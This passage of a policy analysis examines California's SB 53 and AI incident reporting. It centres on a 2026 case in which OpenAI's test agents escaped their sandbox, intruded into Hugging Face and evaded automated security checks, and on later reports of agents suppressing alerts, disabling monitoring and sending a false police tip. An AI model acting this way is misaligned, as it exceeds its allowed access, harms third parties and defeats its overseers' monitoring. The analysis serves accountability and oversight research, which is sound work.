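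OpenAI's reading does have some basis in the framework. The only misalignment danger the table describes at this level depends on long-range autonomy. The framework has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has reached High in any category. If reaching High in cybersecurity were enough by itself, that entry would be partly redundant.

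OpenAI's interpretation still required it to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but its evidence was thin. It had no robust test for this and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. According to the system card, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. This makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that the model could have carried out an attack without human direction, though it doesn't prove it. OpenAI had assumed that the model's hacking ability was High because it couldn't rule that out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

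It is also unclear whether SB 53 made the *Preparedness Framework* binding. OpenAI says it uses a separate, undated document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the Californian law. If that document already applied in February, breaking the *Preparedness Framework* would not in itself have violated SB 53, although a misleading statement about following it might have. Press coverage has reflected this confusion. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but in July *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as a voluntary commitment.

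### What the attorney general did

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not comment on the complaint, even to confirm or deny an investigation. In the autumn it announced actions against OpenAI, but these concerned other events, mainly the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The public therefore still doesn't know whether the state agrees with the Midas Project, or which of OpenAI's documents the state regards as binding.

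On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over those later events. His announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), gives two legal grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which seems like a matter for SB 53, but it does not name SB 53 as a ground. Less than two months earlier, Bonta had mentioned SB 53 as one of the ways California was working to hold AI developers accountable.

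The older laws may be more useful to the state. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 400 proven violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But the state is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

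### Do binding promises become vaguer?

SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can legally weaken it in advance, as long as it publishes and justifies the change. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low floor for this reason. A company needs only to adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly, and change it when necessary instead of violating it.

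In the clearest response to SB 53 so far, Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy the law just before it took effect, and kept its better-known *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary commitment. According to Gallagher, the compliance document is much thinner, defining levels of risk but attaching no binding safeguards to them. This is a critic's reading, since Gallagher belongs to the organization that made the complaint against OpenAI.

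OpenAI's two documents allow a closer comparison.

| | *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (undated) |
|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own policy | Compliance with SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice |
| Harm it covers | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
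| Highest cyber level | Exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or entirely new attacks, without human help | Almost identical wording |
| What follows at that level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Development can continue if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| Categories of risk | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

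The legal document is broader in some ways, since it covers smaller disasters and adds manipulation as a category. But it replaces a fixed consequence with OpenAI's own judgement. It would be fairly easy for an attorney general to show that a company had broken a promise to halt, but much harder to show that it had misjudged an "acceptable" risk.

These cases suggest that SB 53 has given legal force to weaker promises than the companies had already made voluntarily. The law still adds obligations for developers that had promised very little. Gallagher reports that xAI's first draft framework, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders, and that xAI published a fuller version six months after its own deadline. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that missed such a deadline would risk a penalty.

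In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. The case that SB 53 caused this change is weak, although the timing fits, because the commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy and the company already had a separate document for SB 53. The law's ban on misleading statements might still have given Anthropic some reason to remove a promise it no longer expected to keep.

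Competition is a better explanation, and it is the one Anthropic's own staff gave. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that the policy had created enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities, since admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. This pressure resembles strategic ignorance, except that it affects how a company interprets a test instead of whether it runs one.

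Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted such retreats in July 2024, before SB 53 existed. They argued that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Companies were also departing from precise promises before any law bound them. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a standard test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

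Vague language also predates SB 53. The 2025 commentary on OpenAI's framework concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that they work. A model reaches the framework's highest cyber level only if it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston admitted to Nolan in July that this wording leaves room for dispute.

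The size of the penalty is another reason to doubt that the law has much affected the wording. If $1 million is too little to make a company keep its promises, it is probably too little to make the company reword them. Bad publicity and private lawsuits may be stronger incentives, and a company faces both whether or not its promises are legally binding. OpenAI's legal document also serves as its summary for the EU Code of Practice, so European rules may have shaped the text as much as California's did.

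The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex will probably make OpenAI's framework clearer but narrower. OpenAI has said that future versions of the framework will state explicitly that the misalignment safeguards apply only to models with long-range autonomy. Outsiders will then be able to check more easily whether OpenAI has kept its promise, but the promise will cover fewer models. It will also depend on an ability that OpenAI could not reliably measure when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

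### Verdicts on the law

Supporters generally defend SB 53 as a first step. Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, which is quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with structured transparency and gathering evidence for later regulation, without halting the development of an economically important technology. The American Enterprise Institute's report takes a similar position.

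The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote calls the law a critical first step but not the final chapter. It leaves some of the most important questions open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how the state should sort through information about incidents. On this view, much of the law's value depends on decisions that California has yet to make. After finishing their work on the report, one author moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who served on the advisory group, to OpenAI. Few experts on the law are wholly independent of those who must comply with it or administer it.

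Critics mainly object that no one checks the frameworks companies publish. Gallagher argues that the state laws created accountability on paper but no way to verify it. She cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025 but that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain.

Outside audits would only partly answer this criticism. Gallagher writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed the document to be easy to follow. Ball considers the law's lack of detailed requirements a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but doesn't think the companies should either.

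Her preferred model is financial accounting. In the United States, a private body of experts, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules that auditors check companies against, rather than the companies themselves. A federal regulator supervises the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. No such institution exists yet.

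California's yearly review of the law is unlikely to settle this argument, because it covers only the three definitions that determine who has to comply. It doesn't have to consider what a framework must contain, what a developer may redact or what counts as a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to take up those questions.

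## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The incident was the first serious test of the definition of a critical safety incident in SB 53, California's incident reporting law, which had taken effect less than seven months earlier. The law apparently did not require OpenAI to report what had happened, which makes the incident the most direct test so far of the critics' claim that transparency laws miss the information that matters most.

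### Who knew what, and when

The first signs appeared in late May, seven weeks before the public heard anything. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet, both without permission. By July 4, the agents' activity had knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. The company opened a security incident the next day, made repairs and resumed its tests of the models' hacking ability. The people leading that response did not realize that the agents had been communicating. OpenAI now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

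The intrusion into Hugging Face took place between July 9 and 13. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents were active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by them. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test. Metz and Stone report in Bloomberg that the agents also downloaded source code.

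Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and it announced its involvement on July 21.

California and OpenAI describe the discovery differently. OpenAI writes that its investigation connected the agents to Hugging Face on July 20. In its lawsuit, California says that OpenAI claims to have realized it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a sequence of events compatible with both accounts, in which OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation and learned from that exchange that it was responsible.

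The details came out slowly, under pressure from other people in the industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a media event on July 23. The next day the company promised a public technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face, the victim, published the first full account, a 23-page report, in late July. OpenAI, which had contributed to the report, added only a seven-point update to its own announcement when the report came out (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI staff gave more details at a security conference on August 5.

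OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on August 26, three months after the first unauthorized internet access in its timeline. METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only events from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore did not cover the period in which OpenAI missed the early signs, and the public account of those weeks relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

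### Why SB 53 apparently required no report

Soon after the incident became public, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared it with SB 53's definition and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that did not occur. The clauses on model weights and loss of control apply only if someone is killed or injured. Nobody was, so neither clause applies, even though OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense. The third kind requires a catastrophe, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as one.

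The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, requires no injury. But the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. People could reasonably disagree about at least three of these conditions.

**Deception.** In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to complete their task. Evidence from August makes deception more plausible. Metz and Stone report that METR and Redwood found the agents tried to avoid automated security checks at both companies, though they seemed to put less effort into avoiding human detection. Only the checks at OpenAI matter here, because the clause concerns deception of the developer. It is also debatable whether avoiding a check amounts to deceiving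 the people who installed it.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad. The law excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that telling a model to hack with its safeguards switched off naturally encourages it to get around barriers, including those of the test itself. That reply would not cover the first signs in May, which arose in training runs, not an evaluation.

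**Catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet to be that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident caused limited financial harm, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds something to the risk of catastrophe. But the catastrophic risks in the law include serious cyberattacks that AI carries out autonomously and AI that evades human control (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The incident resembled both on a much smaller scale. OpenAI has also called it a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. A regulator could quote those words to argue that the incident met this condition.

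A cautious developer could therefore have reported the incident, but one that preferred not to had a reasonable legal argument that it didn't have to. OpenAI may have told the state. According to KQED, a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which could include the Office of Emergency Services. That office would not have published the report.

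Legislators added the requirement of actual harm while amending SB 53. A California Legislature analysis lists an amendment that limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". An online explainer, *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, also notes that "death or bodily injury" came from amendments. Under the earlier wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control even though nobody was hurt. Illinois enacted the same narrow definition on July 6, three days before the intrusion began.

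Even if SB 53 had applied, the required report would have added little to what OpenAI soon published. According to the statute's text on CounselStack, the report needs only a short description and a few basic facts. If the 15-day period began on July 20, the report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report could leave unanswered, including how hard it was to escape the test environment and whether the company had seen similar behaviour before.

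A report about the events of May could have been much more useful. If the law had covered any unauthorized internet access by a frontier model, and the 15 days had begun on May 26, the state would have received a report by June 10, a month before the intrusion. The state could not have stopped the tests under SB 53, so the report might have changed nothing outside OpenAI. But to prepare it, someone would have had to decide how serious the behaviour was, and the people who handled the July 5 incident might have learned about that behaviour.

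### How the states investigated

State officials sought more information under older laws. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, 2026). A multistate letter of August 4, which the same office published, covers records of any earlier incident in which an OpenAI model had entered a computer system without permission. Also in August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena under its state's law against deceptive trade practices.

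California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of the month. The inquiry also covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic.

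Bonta also had authority over OpenAI through a binding agreement, under which he had approved the company's restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarizes a Politico report that describes the agreement. California would not have a similar agreement with every developer.

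### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

California's most important allegation for transparency is that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but had admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had left at least 54 cases, or about two thirds, out of its public reports.

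The more than 80 incidents were not necessarily all successful cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, and some may have been brief and harmless. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the incidents sound more alike than they may have been. Without a list of the cases, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI withheld serious incidents or reported the serious ones and left out minor ones. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the number was higher than outside researchers had found.

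A regulator would want to hear about some of the known cases. California alleges in a complaint that OpenAI's agents accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. The complaint also cites incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a repository of code that other software relies on.

A later episode raises questions about OpenAI's fixes. On August 26, OpenAI wrote that staff should pause any activity that set off its monitors' most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. California alleges that on September 20, an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run reportedly continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. The alert may not have been in the most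 severe category. Still, outsiders could compare the episode with the 30-minute rule only because OpenAI had published it.

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little publicly available information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and that it refused to give details about all the incidents it knew of. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the state says the full scale of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions".

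OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

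By the state's own account, OpenAI cooperated to some extent, since the company supplied the figure of more than 80. A company facing a lawsuit also has ordinary legal reasons to limit what it hands over. But a regulator can't work out from a total alone what went wrong or whether it could happen at another developer.

### Whether safety statements gave the state grounds to sue

California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under it, the state claims, in part, that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. The state alleges that the company assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

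OpenAI's account supports part of this claim. The company had systems that monitored a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they did not run on the evaluations in which the incident occurred. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That admission does not prove that the earlier assurances were misleading. Much will depend on their exact wording. OpenAI says it was already monitoring many of its largest training runs and most internal use of its coding agents. If it had promised only that much, it may have kept its promise. The state has a stronger case if OpenAI led people to believe that it closely supervised all its dangerous tests.

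OpenAI's public statements about safety thus gave California grounds for only part of its lawsuit. The unfair competition claim also covers the agents' unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The public nuisance claim, which doesn't depend on what OpenAI said about safety, is that unsafe testing endangers a considerable number of people and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value.

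This suggests that transparency laws have an indirect benefit. A developer can avoid making misleading promises by staying silent, but SB 53 requires large developers to describe their safety practices. Prosecutors can then compare those descriptions with what happened, and can sometimes bring cases under older laws with stronger remedies. The benefit shrinks if developers respond with vaguer descriptions.

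The lawsuit could also discourage voluntary disclosure, because the state relies partly on facts that OpenAI published. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's statement in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites research the company published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI published both after receiving the subpoena, so the investigation had not stopped it from disclosing such findings by then. It is too early to know how the lawsuit will affect what OpenAI and its competitors publish.

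### Where the public record came from

None of the main facts about the incident is known to have become public because of SB 53.

| Fact | Date it became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents had entered Hugging Face's systems | July 16 | The victim's announcement |
| OpenAI's models were responsible | July 21 | OpenAI's announcement |
| An OpenAI team had noticed early signs in late May | August 26 | OpenAI's report |
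| The agents had tried to avoid automated security checks | August 26 | METR and Redwood's analysis, which OpenAI had requested |
| OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times | November 16 | California's lawsuit, based on OpenAI's admission to investigators |

The incident supports the critics' claim that transparency laws miss safety-critical information. OpenAI's information would have mattered to a competent regulator, and Bonta opened an investigation once the facts were public. Yet the law California had passed to collect such information apparently did not cover it.

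The incident gives much less support to the claim that disclosure duties cause silence. OpenAI disclosed it without a clear legal duty to do so, and there is no evidence that the company left the tests unmonitored to avoid having to report problems. The computing power needed for monitoring is a simpler explanation, since OpenAI said in August that the new safeguards require a meaningful amount of it. Poor internal communication also played a part.

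SB 53 requires OpenAI to give officials confidential summaries on internal use. If those summaries covered this model, officials may have known more than the public did. Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for restricting how officials can share such information, because the federal government is usually better placed to act on threats to national security.

Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well once the incident was public, but Hugging Face, the victim, had detected and announced the attack before OpenAI knew its models were involved. OpenAI might have published its findings anyway. On July 20, it disclosed a separate incident in which an unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. But both incidents had left traces outside the company, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an incident that only its own staff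 could see.

When KQED published its report in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed failures to contain their models. In Anthropic's case, a researcher had asked an early version of its Mythos model to leave an isolated system, and the model went further than asked. KQED warned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and others didn't mean they had had no such incidents.

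The warning soon proved justified. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had escaped in similar ways, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. By November, Google had also disclosed similar attacks by its models, according to *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*, a Turkish report on the lawsuit by TRT Haber. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted its rivals to search their own records, and may have made it easier for them to admit a failure because they would not be alone.

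Monitoring remains a weakness across the industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that groups such as METR have told the US Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or rely on instructions to restrain them. If these methods miss an incident, the developer cannot disclose it, even if the law requires disclosure.

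### OpenAI's request to extend the law

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law, which it had lobbied against the year before.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development and monitor the model for potential serious incidents. The Next Web reports that OpenAI defined these as behaviour that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

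This would fill an important gap by adding a duty to look for incidents and by covering incidents in which no one is killed or injured. The Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly qualify. But the proposed definition covers only threats to third parties, so it would leave out an attack confined to OpenAI's own systems. It might also leave out the first signs in May, when agents reached the internet without permission. A regulator would then miss the kind of early warning that could have prevented the July intrusion.

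Arnold and Llerena propose a broader test. They would require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, for example by revealing an unexpected ability or a security failure. Model theft and loss of control would count even if they harmed nobody. To limit the burden, a developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller report after dealing with the problem. An agency could adjust the rules over time and demand further details. The main difficulty is that developers would have to judge which events were surprising enough to report, and the agency would need to set clear rules to keep those judgements consistent.

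Some people questioned OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties might be necessary safeguards but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't absorb the cost. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety advocacy group, found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers.

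The proposal came in the final days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether there was time to pass it. There is no confirmation that it passed. In early October, Bonta's office said it was ready to enforce two recently enacted AI laws, one on companion chatbots for children and the other on toys with chatbots. It did not mention an amendment to SB 53, and neither did press reports on the November lawsuit.

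## Confidential reporting, outside audits and whistleblowers

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may make other developers more reluctant to disclose their own failures. Confidential reporting can avoid this problem because nobody publishes the reports. American aviation has used such a system for fifty years.

### How aviation separates reporting from punishment

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a United Airlines incident two months earlier had foreshadowed the accident, but United had shared the warning only within the company.

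The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year. Pilots had little reason to trust it, because the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules. The FAA recognized this problem and asked NASA to act as a third party, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA receives the reports and has no power to punish anyone.

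Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the person who sent it. They remove all identifying details, return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, and destroy the original. That slip is the pilot's proof of having reported. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it imposes no fine or suspension as long as:

- the violation was inadvertent;
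- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have noticed it.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call drowned out part of an air traffic control instruction, so he thought he had permission to enter restricted airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could kill people another time.

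The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By then it had received more than two million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. NASA can't order anyone to fix hazards, but some recipients of its alerts do fix them. For example, after a 2023 alert about a confusing taxiway at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted warning and move it closer to the runway.

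It is much harder to show that the system has prevented crashes. The program's director, quoted by the business aviation association NBAA (2012), credited the reports with producing the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. She did not measure the rule's effect on accidents. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, a study of 2,208 reports from European pilots, found that confidential reporting helps people learn from incidents, but this does not show that it reduces accidents.

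The FAA warns that people under-report and that the reports are generally unsuitable for identifying trends. When the New York Times found that near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade, it couldn't tell whether flying had become more dangerous or pilots were reporting more, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls*. The record suggests that the system finds hazards the regulator would probably have missed, and that people fix some of them.

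### Why AI is a harder case

NASA can keep a pilot who reports an incident anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual incident may be enough to identify the developer. An employee's anonymous report may be just as easy to trace if only five people were working on the model that night.

Pilots and AI developers also have different incentives. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die in a crash, while a developer can gain from a risk that falls mostly on others. The FAA's immunity protects individuals who made honest mistakes, and lawmakers may be less willing to offer it to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Under rules like the FAA's, OpenAI might have earned immunity by reporting the unauthorized internet access that its staff noticed in late May 2026. The Hugging Face intrusion probably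 would not have qualified, because it was closer to an accident than a near miss.

A reader who replied to Accascina's essay raised another difference between aviation and AI. Air traffic controllers can see on radar that a plane has strayed, even if the pilot doesn't report it. No official can monitor an AI company in a similar way, so a developer that reports nothing is less likely to be caught than a pilot who does the same.

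Unlike pilots, who usually know what they did, AI developers often don't know what their agents did. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that the company didn't detect it until late September. Investigators also have no settled method for explaining such behaviour. A security consultant quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* points out that an agent's failure may not recur and may leave nothing to patch.

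GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, addresses several of these gaps. It recommends requiring developers to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its developer, and report near misses as well as incidents. Independent investigators would examine the most serious events. To encourage early and frank reports, governments would test "safe harbor" arrangements, which limit the legal consequences for a company that comes forward.

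### New reporting channels in the United States

In October 2026, three federal agencies opened a voluntary channel that adopts some of these ideas. The standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber defence agency CISA asked developers to share information about "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. Hoefer explains that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition also distinguishes these incidents from cases in which an attacker tricks the model into misbehaving.

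This definition is much broader than the one in California's SB 53, and would probably cover the first signs at OpenAI in May. The agencies also want to hear about near misses. They ask developers to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and to investigate the cause before restarting a system.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said in the same month that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. But a frank report of what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it contains the information a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. Hoefer identifies this as a central tension in incident reporting, and California's use of OpenAI's own figures shows that the danger to companies is real.

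In August, members of an alliance of more than 120 technology organizations, set up by the chipmaker Nvidia, published plans for an industry reporting channel called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, warn anyone affected, and analyse the causes together. No single company would control the findings.

Accascina supports the idea but objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. The participating organizations would run the exchange themselves, and governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". The draft also makes publication subject to safety considerations, and he asks whose safety this means. He would keep individual reports confidential and publish the lessons by default, as ASRS does. He would not let the company involved be the only judge of what is safe to publish.

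### What developers send to the EU's AI Office

The European Union already has a working system of confidential reports. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what signatories send to the AI Office. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

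The main document is the *model report*, which a developer normally sends before putting a model on the European market. It describes the model, the developer's risk assessment and safeguards, and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It must also describe the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Developers generally have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

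The AI Office receives this report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Developers need to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is necessary to assess or reduce a severe risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial details. In California, by contrast, developers publish their safety frameworks and system cards, but no official routinely receives the unredacted text.

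Serious incident reports also go to the AI Office. The code requires each report to include a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, a root cause analysis and the corrective action, as summarized in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). After the first report, the developer sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The developer must also watch the press and research papers for incidents it may have missed.

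Those who report AI incidents under the EU AI Act have less protection than those who report in aviation. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. But the Commission has not promised to waive penalties for what the report reveals.

GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident, while California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The European rules worked better here, but they did not require an independent investigation or make OpenAI tell other developers what it had learned.

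### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision was "very cooperative" until the Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself.

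In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. On November 6, it followed up by asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and whether anyone in Europe was affected. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission was asking because the companies' incident reports had not given it an overall picture and it had learned of some cases from the press. The picture was incomplete partly because the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

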